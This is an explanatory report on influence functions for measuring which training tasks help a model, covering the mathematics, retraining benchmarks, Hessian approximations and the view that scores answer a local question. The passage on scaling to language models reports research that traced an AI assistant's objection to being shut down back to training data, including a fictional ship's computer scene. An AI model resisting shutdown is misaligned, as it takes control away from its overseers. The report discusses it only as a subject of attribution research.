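# Influence functions for measuring which training tasks help a model, and the critique that they act as linear surrogates

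## What it means for one training task to help another

Influence functions are a method from statistics for estimating how a trained model would change if some of its training data were given more or less weight. They are appealing because they don't require retraining the model. Researchers apply them to single training examples and to whole training tasks. A training task here is a named group of examples, such as a dataset, a skill or a family of data, that is included in or left out of training as a unit. Influence scores for tasks should show which ones helped or hurt the model's performance on a target task. Critics argue that the scores are a linear approximation of a nonlinear relationship and that they miss the effects of combining tasks.

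In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) had a language model turn passages from 110 papers on motor control and its disorders into eight types of exercise, including definitions, multiple-choice questions and critiques of a study's methods. They used these exercises to fine-tune (further train) Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. One aim was to improve its answers to multi-hop questions, which require chaining several facts, and for that test they kept multi-hop questions out of the training data. Training on the other seven types in equal parts raised accuracy from 20% to 22%. Dropping the critiques and two other types raised it to 34%. Seven types allow 127 different mixtures, and testing each one requires a fine-tuning run, so it would be useful to know in advance which types help.

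### Task weights and the performance function

The target task is the task whose test loss one wants to explain, multi-hop questions in this case. Loss is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the right ones, so lower is better. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, set the problem up as follows. There are $K$ training tasks $T_1, \dots, T_K$, and a vector of task weights $s = (s_1, \dots, s_K)$, where $s_k = 1$ puts task $k$ into training and $s_k = 0$ leaves it out. A model $f_W$ with parameters $W$ then trains on the weighted loss

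$$\hat{L}(f_W, s) = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} s_j} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k \, \ell_k(f_W, T_k),$$

where $\ell_k$ is the loss on task $k$. The fraction in front makes this an average over the included tasks and does not move the minimum. Write $\hat{W}(s)$ for the parameters that minimise it. The performance function is the target-task loss of the resulting model:

$$F(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell_{\text{test}}(f_{\hat{W}(s)}, T_{\text{test}})\right].$$

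Everything that follows is about the shape of $F$. Weights don't have to be 0 or 1. At $s_k = 0.9$, task $k$ counts nine tenths as much as usual, and influence functions are based on small changes like this.

The plainest measure of a task's contribution is the leave-one-out effect. Train once with every task, train again without task $k$, and subtract:

$$\text{LOO}_k = F(\mathbf{1}) - F(\mathbf{1} - e_k).$$

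Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones and $e_k$ has a one in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. If the target loss is 1.2 with the task and 1.5 without it, the effect is −0.3. **Throughout this report, a negative score means that the task helps by lowering the target loss.** For results in accuracy or reward, where higher is better, a positive score means that the task helps.

Measuring leave-one-out effects for all $K$ tasks takes $K+1$ training runs. This is feasible for seven small fine-tuning jobs but not for a large model with hundreds of data sources. These runs also give the value of $F$ at only $K+1$ points. Finding the loss for every subset of tasks takes up to $2^K$ runs, which is more than a million at $K = 20$. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) covered every subset in one experiment with eight groups of modular-arithmetic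 problems, which required training on each of the 256 subsets three times.

In the definition above, leaving a task out doesn't change the other tasks' data. Siboni and Rostami instead held every run at 6,000 examples, so a dropped task's share went to the others. When the total is fixed, a task can look harmful merely because its examples replaced more useful ones from other tasks.

### Transfer and interaction

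When training on one task helps another, the effect is usually called positive transfer, and when it hurts, negative transfer. In *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023) measure both relative to a model trained only on the target task. Transfer from a set of source tasks is positive if adding them to the target's own data improves the result, and negative if it makes the result worse. Using a collection of 51 classification tasks, they paired a target with each of the other 50 in turn. For each of the four targets they plot, some source tasks helped and others hurt.

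Transfer also depends on which task is trained on and which is tested. When Siboni and Rostami replaced an average exercise type in the training mixture with definitions, accuracy on multi-hop questions rose by 5.3 percentage points. When they replaced it with multi-hop questions instead, accuracy on definitions fell by 1.2 points. A measure of how similar two tasks are cannot capture this difference, because it gives the same value in both directions.

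Li and colleagues start with the target task alone and add other tasks, while the leave-one-out effect is the change from removing one task from the full set. The two approaches can disagree because of interaction, the part of a task's effect that depends on which other tasks are present.

Suppose someone has to cook dinner from a French cookbook. A course in French is no use to a person who can't cook, and a cooking course is no use to a person who can't read the recipe. With both courses there is dinner. Call the loss 1 when dinner fails and 0 when it succeeds. Added alone, each course has an effect of zero. Removed from the pair, each has a leave-one-out effect of −1, and the two effects sum to −2 although the loss can fall by only 1. Two French courses for someone who already cooks give the reverse pattern. Either is enough, so removing one changes nothing and both leave-one-out effects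 are zero, yet removing both ruins the meal. For two tasks the interaction is

$$F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0),$$

which comes to −1 for the courses that need each other and +1 for the pair that duplicate each other. Where it is zero, effects add up and the starting point makes no difference.

Interactions between tasks can be troublingly large in real training. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, separately and in combination. Training on mathematics alone changed the model's average coding score by −3.23 points, and training on puzzles alone changed it by +3.89. If these effects were additive, training on both would have left the score about where it was. Instead, it fell by 22.56 points, from 67.46 to 44.90. The paper reports only one score per mixture, and every mixture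 containing mathematics used the mathematics training settings, so the puzzle-only and combined runs differ in settings as well as data. Still, the settings seem unlikely to explain all of a 23-point gap.

There is also evidence that some kinds of training data help more when combined. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared 52 open-weight language models with documented pretraining data and estimated a bonus for pairs of domains that appear together. The bonus was largest for code with mathematics and code with science. These are associations across models that were not trained for this study. The formula also sets the bonus to zero when either domain is missing, so it partly assumes that the benefit requires both.

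The exhaustive arithmetic experiment is cleaner because Heidari and colleagues could compute exactly how much of the variation in accuracy across the 256 subsets an additive rule leaves unexplained. It was about 22% at the end of training and as high as 66% earlier. Interactions also changed sign during training. Two random halves of the hardest problems complemented each other while the model was learning to solve them, but were largely redundant by the end.

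### Checking predictions against retraining

Any method for scoring tasks with little compute implies predictions about $F$, which researchers test by retraining. They draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and compare the actual target losses with the predicted ones, commonly using Pearson or Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of losses lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only their ranks, so it measures how well the method orders the subsets.

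The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). LDS is the Spearman correlation, across training subsets, between the summed scores of the tasks in each subset and the results of retraining on that subset, averaged over the test queries. An invented example has four training tasks with scores A = −0.40, B = −0.10, C = +0.10 and D = −0.25, one target, and five subsets of two tasks each.

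| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.50 | 2 | 1.20 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | −0.30 | 4 | 1.55 | 3 | 1 |
| A, D | −0.65 | 1 | 1.30 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.00 | 5 | 1.90 | 5 | 0 |
| B, D | −0.35 | 3 | 1.70 | 4 | 1 |

Rank 1 is the lowest loss. With $M$ subsets and squared rank differences $d^2$, Spearman's formula gives

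$$1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{M(M^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

The Pearson correlation on the same numbers is 0.89. Both ordering mistakes come from scoring task D too high. Doubling all four scores would leave the LDS at 0.8 because the ranks would not change, so a high LDS does not guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size.

Five subsets are far too few for real use. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae and colleagues, 2024) used 100 and trained several models on each. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026), Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse point out that the ordinary Spearman estimate is biased when there are few subsets, and they apply a classical correction. The correction changes 0.8 to 1.0 on the five subsets above, which mostly shows that five subsets are too few for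 a reliable estimate. On an image classifier, 32 subsets with the correction gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it.

The LDS can fail to capture interactions between training tasks. Suppose there are two interchangeable French courses and two interchangeable cooking courses, and making dinner requires one of each. By symmetry, all four courses should get the same score, so every pair has the same sum and the LDS is undefined, even though four of the six pairs produce dinner and two do not. Heidari and colleagues analyze this structure using abstract training groups. In one of their retraining experiments, a nonlinear model's direct predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes, but the correlation was only 0.39 when the predictions were reduced to one score per group and summed. Zhang and colleagues also report an LDS for nonlinear models but compute it from the direct predictions,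 so LDS figures from different papers are not always comparable.

### Why random seeds cap the score

Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. The same subset yields a somewhat different loss with a different seed, and no method that uses only the data can predict this difference. The definition of $F$ therefore contains an expectation, the average over seeds, which real experiments can only approximate with a handful of runs.

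Vary and colleagues write down how much this costs. Let $\sigma_F^2$ be the variance in loss that comes from the choice of subset, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance that comes from the seed, and $\lambda = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 / \sigma_F^2$. If an experimenter averages $R$ seeds per subset, then

$$\text{measured correlation} = \frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}.$$

The formula is for Pearson correlation, and the Spearman version behaves almost the same. Setting the true correlation to 1 gives the ceiling, which is the best score a perfect method could get. Vary and colleagues measured the median $\lambda$ values below, and the ceilings follow from the formula.

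| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Ceiling, one seed | Ceiling, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT on QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (encyclopedia text) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A one-seed score of 0.45 would therefore be close to perfect on the photographs but mediocre on the question-answering data. These experiments compared random halves of one dataset. Dropping whole tasks probably changes the loss more, which would raise the highest achievable score. The leave-one-out effect is the difference between two losses, so it contains the noise from both.

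Using more seeds raises the ceiling on the LDS but requires more runs. For example, 100 subsets with five seeds each require 500 trained models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the ceiling by fixing the starting parameters and the data order, so that only the choice of data can change the outcome. This changes the question to how one particular training run would have gone, whereas the usual LDS concerns the average run.

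### Five views of the scores

Researchers disagree about what influence scores measure. The traditional view is that influence functions estimate what retraining would show. Another view is that they describe only a model that stays near its current parameters, so they shouldn't be judged against retraining. Li and colleagues hold that a linear model fitted to the results of actual retraining works better than influence functions. Zhang and colleagues object that both methods miss interactions. Ilyas and Engstrom hold that influence functions predict retraining well when the derivative is computed exactly, and they blame poor approximations for the method's reputation.

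## The view that influence functions estimate retraining

On the traditional view, a task's influence score estimates its leave-one-out effect with little compute. The method dates from the robust statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning. The estimate uses the slope of $F$ at the full training set, which depends only on gradients and curvature that one can compute from the already trained model. It is accurate if $F$ is close to a straight line between including the task and leaving it out.

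### Deriving the score

Start with a model trained on all $K$ tasks. Its parameters $\hat{W}$ minimise the average task loss $\hat{L}(W) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \ell_j(W)$. Now raise the weight of task $k$ from 1 to $1 + \varepsilon$. The factor $1/K$ can stay as it is. The new parameters $\hat{W}_\varepsilon$ minimise

$$\hat{L}(W) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\,\ell_k(W).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

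$$\nabla \hat{L}(\hat{W}_\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\nabla \ell_k(\hat{W}_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the parameters have moved only a little. Call the move $\Delta = \hat{W}_\varepsilon - \hat{W}$ and expand the equation around the old parameters, keeping only first-order terms. The old gradient $\nabla\hat{L}(\hat{W})$ is zero because the old model was also at a minimum. What remains is

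$$H\Delta + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}\nabla \ell_k(\hat{W}) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \approx -\frac{\varepsilon}{K} H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k(\hat{W}),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. Multiplying the move by the gradient of the target loss and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the influence function:

$$\mathcal{I}_k = -\frac{1}{K}\,\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}(\hat{W})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k(\hat{W}).$$

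Removing the task means setting $\varepsilon = -1$, which changes the target loss by about $-\mathcal{I}_k$. The leave-one-out effect $F(\mathbf{1}) - F(\mathbf{1} - e_k)$ is therefore about $\mathcal{I}_k$, with the same sign and units. Zhang and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula in their main text, although the derivation in their appendix produces it.

The task gradient gives the direction in which the task pulls the parameters, and the target gradient gives how moving them changes the target loss. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. The same pull moves them much less in directions where the training loss curves steeply than where it is nearly flat, because even a small move in a steeply curved direction greatly increases the loss on the other data. Koh and Liang describe this as the resistance of the other training points.

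The derivation requires an exact minimum and an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss, which has at most one minimum, and a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues, which is always invertible. Using the slope to predict a removal also requires $F$ to stay nearly straight from $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\varepsilon = -1$. Removing one example out of 50,000 changes the training objective very little, but removing one task out of seven takes away a seventh of it.

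### A worked example

Suppose a café wants to predict its bills with the model

$$\text{bill} = w_1 \times \text{coffees} + w_2 \times \text{cakes}.$$

The model's two parameters are the prices it learns for a coffee and a cake. The café has two training tasks. One is the archive of 28 receipts: ten for a coffee, eight for a cake and ten for one of each. The other is two new receipts for a cake, one at 5 and one at 6. Each task's loss is half the sum of the squared errors on its receipts. Suppose the best fit to all 30 receipts is 3 for a coffee and 4 for a cake. The target task is a single bill of 2 for a coffee. The model predicts 3, so the target loss is 0.5.

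On the new receipts the model predicts 4, which is too low by 1 and by 2. Their gradients are $(0, -1)$ and $(0, -2)$, so the task gradient is $(0, -3)$. The target gradient is $(1, 0)$. Adding up the second derivatives over the receipts and dividing by $K = 2$ gives

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 5 \\ 5 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{15}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

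and the score of the new receipts is

$$-\frac{1}{2} \times \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \frac{1}{15}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix} = -0.1.$$

So the cake receipts help the model price a coffee. They raise the model's price for a cake, and the ten mixed receipts then lower its price for a coffee towards the correct value of 2. The target gradient involves only the coffee price and the task gradient involves only the cake price, so their dot product is zero. The effect comes entirely from the off-diagonal 5s in the Hessian.

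Retraining on the archive alone gives prices of 3.115 and 3.769 and a target loss of 0.622. The true leave-one-out effect is therefore −0.122. The influence score has the right sign and is about four fifths of the true size. The score is more accurate for smaller changes. Cutting the weight of the new receipts from 1 to 0.9 raises the target loss by 0.0102, compared with the predicted 0.0100.

The archive has a score of +0.1, so it seems to hurt. Multiplying every task weight by the same number leaves the model unchanged, so the $K$ scores at an exact minimum always add up to zero (unless the loss has a separate regularisation term). Giving more weight to the archive is equivalent to giving less to the new receipts. But removing the archive would leave the model with no information about the price of a coffee. The score is a slope measured with all 30 receipts, so it can't be used to predict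 what happens when 28 of them are removed.

### From examples to tasks

Most papers score single examples, but these scores can be combined into task scores because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. A task's score is the sum of its examples' scores if its loss is the sum of their losses, and the mean if its loss is the mean. The choice between sum and mean has to match how the model was trained. If it was trained on mean losses, the café's two new receipts would count as much as the whole archive, and summing example scores would exaggerate the influence of large tasks.

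Adding up the effects of individual examples is exact for derivatives, but for removals it assumes that each example has the same effect whether or not the rest of its group is present. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, trace this additivity to the first-order expansion, which discards every term in which two examples appear together. In the café example, retraining without the cheaper new receipt gives an effect of −0.036, and retraining without the more expensive one gives −0.074. These add up to −0.110, but removing both gives −0.122, because each receipt partly makes up for the loss of the other.

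### Where the scores match retraining

Influence functions estimate retraining well for convex models. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and picked a test image that the model misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest influence scores, they retrained the model without that image. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely.

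They also tested whether the formula needs the inverse Hessian, using a model that distinguishes 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, and every image of a 1 seemed to hurt. The full formula showed that many of the harmful images were 7s that looked quite different from the test image.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on a regularised logistic regression fitted to 455 samples from the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset. They compared each training sample's influence score on one randomly chosen test sample with the result of retraining from scratch without that training sample. The Pearson correlation was 0.97. They also fitted a linear model to the results of 1,000 retrainings on random subsets of 430 samples, and its coefficients had a correlation of 0.98 with the leave-one-out results. The influence scores were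 almost as accurate and required only one trained model.

This case is close to the most favourable possible for influence functions, because the loss has a single minimum and each removal takes away about 0.2% of the data. A neural network's loss has many minima, training usually stops before reaching one, and the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. The failures of influence functions in retraining tests on neural networks led some researchers to conclude that they estimate something other than the effect of retraining.

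### Replacing the Hessian

Even if a neural network met the conditions, its Hessian would be too large to use, with $10^{18}$ entries for a billion parameters. For a large model, researchers therefore compute the vector $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_{\text{test}}$, or an approximation of it, once for each target, without ever computing $H^{-1}$ itself. They then take the vector's dot product with each task's gradient. Scoring a hundred tasks against one target takes one such calculation and a hundred dot products.

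**The Gauss–Newton matrix.** The usual starting point is to split the Hessian in two:

$$H = G + R, \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^\top H_i^{\text{out}} J_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $H_i^{\text{out}}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ never has negative eigenvalues for the usual loss functions. Using it alone amounts to treating the network as linear in its parameters near $\hat{W}$. The discarded part, $R$, contains the curvature of the network. It is small when the model fits nearly every training example and tends to be larger early in training and in deep networks.

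$G$ can still have eigenvalues of zero, so researchers damp it by adding a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, then invert $G + \lambda I$. The inverse divides by $\sigma + \lambda$ instead of by each eigenvalue $\sigma$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the contribution of a direction with an eigenvalue of 10 hardly changes, while that of a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001 shrinks by a factor of 11. Too much damping can make the scores badly wrong. In the café example, adding 5 to the diagonal shrinks the score from −0.1 to −0.0375. As damping grows, the ranking of tasks approaches the one a plain dot product of gradients would give.

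**Conjugate gradient and LiSSA.** These methods avoid building the matrix. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector costs about as much as computing a gradient, and both methods find $H^{-1}v$ through a series of such products. Conjugate gradient treats the problem as minimising $\frac{1}{2}t^\top H t - v^\top t$, which has its minimum at $t = H^{-1}v$. Each step requires a pass over all the training data. LiSSA uses small random batches instead and repeats the update

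$$r_j = v + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde{G} + \lambda I)\right) r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde{G}$ is an estimate of $G$ from one batch and $\alpha$ is a step size. After many steps $\alpha r_j$ approaches the answer. In Koh and Liang's MNIST test, ten repeats of 5,000 steps were enough, with one image per step. That is 50,000 draws in total, fewer than the 55,000 training images.

LiSSA works like the geometric series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, which converges slowly when $a$ is small. For $a = 0.5$, five terms give 1.94, close to the true value of 2, but for $a = 0.01$, a hundred terms give only 63 instead of 100. LiSSA likewise converges slowly in directions of low curvature. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after $J$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping.

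LiSSA often needs thousands of steps on large networks, its step size is hard to tune, and each new target requires a fresh run. Wang and colleagues point to public comparisons in which it did worse than a plain dot product of gradients. So when a paper reports that influence functions failed, it matters which solver produced the scores. Zhang and colleagues name LiSSA as their solver in the main text but conjugate gradient in the appendix.

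**K-FAC and EK-FAC.** Another option is to give the matrix a simple structure that makes it easy to invert. K-FAC ignores all curvature that links different layers, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has $10^{12}$ entries. K-FAC then treats the layer's inputs $a$ as statistically independent of the gradients $g$ at its outputs:

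$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] \otimes \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Inverting the product only requires inverting the two factors, which here have a million entries each. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of this approximation but measures the eigenvalues again from actual gradients. This corrects the amount of curvature in each direction but can't correct the directions themselves.

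Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, starts with the EK-FAC answer and refines it with an iterative solver that uses products with the actual Gauss–Newton matrix. It also uses EK-FAC to rescale each step so that directions of low curvature converge faster.

**Random projection.** *TRAK* replaces the network with a linear classifier whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output, defined as $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. For such a classifier, one step of Newton's method approximates the effect of leaving out an example. TRAK compresses each gradient to a much shorter vector by multiplying it by a random matrix, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert directly. It averages the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. Zhang and colleagues adapt TRAK to tasks by averaging the compressed gradients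 of each task's examples.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis, separates the errors introduced by TRAK's approximations. The one-step approximation adds almost no error. Replacing the network with a linear model adds a lot, although the most influential examples still stand out. Compression can add much more, and with too few dimensions TRAK may fail to find even those examples. The formal results cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, so they don't apply directly to most large networks.

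**No curvature at all.** TracIn follows the course of training instead of analysing its endpoint. A training step on task $k$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla\ell_k$, which changes the target loss by about $-\eta_t\nabla\ell_{\text{test}}^\top\nabla\ell_k$. Adding these changes up over saved checkpoints $W_t$ gives

$$-\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla\ell_{\text{test}}(W_t)^\top \nabla\ell_k(W_t).$$

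TracIn's definition has no minus sign, so positive scores mark helpful data. Its sum leaves out how a change at one step would alter all later steps. Gradient similarity is simpler because it uses a single dot product or cosine at the final checkpoint. *Under the Influence* (2026) treats it as an influence function in which the identity matrix replaces the Hessian. In the café example, both methods give the cake receipts a score of exactly zero because the receipts' gradient doesn't involve the price of a coffee at any checkpoint.

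**Segmented unrolling.** Differentiating through the training process itself does include these later effects, and it doesn't require the model to have reached a minimum. A separate view is based on doing this exactly at every step. SOURCE, a method from Bae and colleagues that takes less computation, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. The effect of changing a weight is then one finite series per segment, and each series is calculated much like the inverse-Hessian product above.

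| Method | What replaces the inverse Hessian | What it loses | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped Gauss–Newton, exact | $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ | The network's own curvature; part of the low-curvature directions | Inverting the full matrix, feasible only for small models |
| Conjugate gradient | An iterative solution on all the data | Accuracy, if it stops early | A pass over the data per step, for each target |
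| LiSSA | An iterative solution on small batches | Mostly low-curvature directions, if it stops early | Often thousands of steps for each target |
| EK-FAC | One factored block per layer | Links between layers; some structure within them | One fit per model, then little per target |
| ASTRA | An iterative solution that starts from EK-FAC | The network's own curvature; a small solver error | An EK-FAC fit, then up to a few hundred steps per target |
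| TRAK | A small matrix of compressed gradients | The network's nonlinearity; whatever compression removes | Training several models and computing their gradients |
| TracIn | The identity matrix, at several checkpoints | All curvature | Gradients at each checkpoint |
| Gradient similarity | The identity matrix, at the end of training | All curvature and the course of training | Gradients at one checkpoint |
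| SOURCE | One approximate solution per training segment | Changes within a segment | Gradients and a curvature fit for each segment |

The choice of method can change the results greatly. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts and checked whether the scores picked out the documents that taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of them and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. However, a method could do badly at finding sources and still predict retraining reasonably well.

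### Scaling to language models

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It was the first paper to use EK-FAC for influence functions, and it limited the calculation to the models' multilayer perceptron layers, which contain most of the parameters. EK-FAC matched LiSSA's accuracy and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several targets.

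The training gradients were still a problem. Computing one for every sequence in the pretraining data would take as much compute as pretraining, and would have to be repeated for every target. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed the target-side vectors so that hundreds of them fit in memory, and compared each training gradient with many targets at once. They scanned at least 10 million sequences for most of their experiments. Scoring tasks requires fewer gradient computations because each task needs only one gradient, which can be estimated from a sample of its examples.

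The results suggested that larger models generalise more abstractly. One of the replies studied was an AI assistant's objection to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer, Hal, asks the departing crew why they can't stay.

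These results are not evidence that the scores predict retraining. Grosse and colleagues thought retraining was both too expensive and the wrong test, so they compared the scores with how a model changes when it has to stay near its current parameters and outputs. On that test, both EK-FAC and LiSSA did better than a dot product of gradients.

### Gains from better curvature

If the formula is sound and poor approximations hold it back, more accurate curvature should bring the scores closer to retraining. Hong and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits. For each setting, they then retrained 5,000 models, using 50 seeds for each of 100 random halves of the data. The LDS generally fell with each further approximation. The exact Hessian did about as well as or slightly better than the Gauss–Newton matrix,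 followed in order by its layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

They also calculated each step's share of the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. The figures below are for an eight-layer network. A negative share means the score rose at that step.

| Approximation added | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
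| No links between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Factored blocks with corrected eigenvalues (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| No eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

An approximation can be close to the original matrix and still make the scores much worse. After 10 epochs (passes over the data), switching to the Gauss–Newton matrix caused under 4% of the total error in curvature but 72% of the fall in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the links between layers caused 8% of the error and 47% of the fall. This counts against EK-FAC, which drops those links. But the networks were very small, and the experiments used neither damping nor transformers, the architecture behind language models, so the percentages may be quite different for a language model.

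Wang and colleagues worked with larger models, comparing ASTRA with EK-FAC on two regression datasets, three image datasets and GPT-2 fine-tuned on encyclopedia text. For each, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data and predicted the results for 100 test queries. ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting. It reached around 0.5 in many of them, and often 0.6 when the researchers averaged the scores from several trained models. The gain was largest for ResNet-9, an image classifier, where the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging. EK-FAC had more room for improvement there because it needs extra simplifications for convolutional layers like those in ResNet-9.

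A further experiment by Wang and colleagues helps explain the gains. They sorted the directions in parameter space by curvature, and when they computed scores from only the more steeply curved ones, the LDS dropped considerably. The solver converged early in the steep directions, but the LDS kept rising as it converged in the flatter ones. Heavy damping, early stopping and some forms of compression all weaken or discard these flat directions, so they may make the scores much less accurate. ASTRA usually converged in under 200 steps. On the four datasets where the researchers compared it with the ordinary solver, ASTRA used the same step size throughout, while the ordinary solver's best step size varied a hundredfold.

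An LDS of 0.5 or 0.6 is well short of a perfect prediction, and random seeds explain little of the gap on GPT-2. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 models for that test, ten for each subset. With ten models per subset, the noise that Vary and colleagues measured for GPT-2 on the same text would limit the LDS to about 0.98. Averaging over several trained models helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC, and on one of the clothing-image tasks most of ASTRA's advantage appeared only after averaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that once the curvature is accurate, the main remaining obstacle in such cases is the assumption that training has a single best solution.

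## The view that influence functions answer a different, local question

The traditional derivation assumes that training has a single best solution, but neural networks usually have many. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with retraining on a range of networks and found that the match varied widely. For handwritten digits, the Pearson correlation was as high as 0.95 with a small convolutional network but only 0.24 with ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried. Poor approximations of the Hessian can't fully explain the mismatch. On a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, they could compute the Hessian exactly, and the Spearman correlation still fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when they trained without weight decay, a penalty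 on large parameters.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) accept that the scores match leave-one-out retraining poorly but reject the conclusion drawn from this. In their view, an influence score accurately estimates how an already trained model would shift if it had to stay close to its current parameters and predictions, which is a different question from what a new model would be like.

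### Five steps from retraining to the score

Bae and colleagues go from leave-one-out retraining to the influence score in five steps and measure how much the model's outputs change at each. They call the differences due to warm starts, proximity and non-convergence "gaps", because each comes from changing the question. They reserve "error" for linearization and the solver, which make the answer less accurate.

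The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of two ways of retraining without the removed data. A cold start begins with random parameters, while a warm start continues from the current ones, which is closer to what an influence score estimates. Both reach the same parameters if the loss has a single minimum, but not otherwise. Suppose a second café has an archive of receipts for one coffee and one cake together, always at 7, and a few receipts for a coffee alone at 3. A model trained on both learns the right prices, 3 and 4. If the coffee receipts are then removed, a model that starts again with both prices at zero raises them equally and stops at 3.50 each. A model that starts at 3 and 4 doesn't change, because these prices already fit every remaining receipt. Basu and colleagues had used warm starts as their standard of comparison and found them close to cold starts, but Bae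 and colleagues found large differences.

**The proximity gap.** Adding damping to the Hessian has the same effect as penalising the model for moving away from its current parameters. In the original café, retraining without the two new cake receipts raises the price of a coffee by 0.115. With a damping of 5, the price rises by only 0.041, which is the correct answer for a model retrained with that penalty.

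The **non-convergence gap** arises because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so a warm start changes the model even if no data is missing. Suppose the original café stops training when its prices are 3 for a coffee and 3 for a cake. Resuming with all the receipts would raise the price of a cake to 4, while resuming without the two expensive cake receipts would raise it to 3.77. Removing those receipts therefore lowers the price by 0.23, even though the price rises during the extra training. When Basu and colleagues trained their original ImageNet model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

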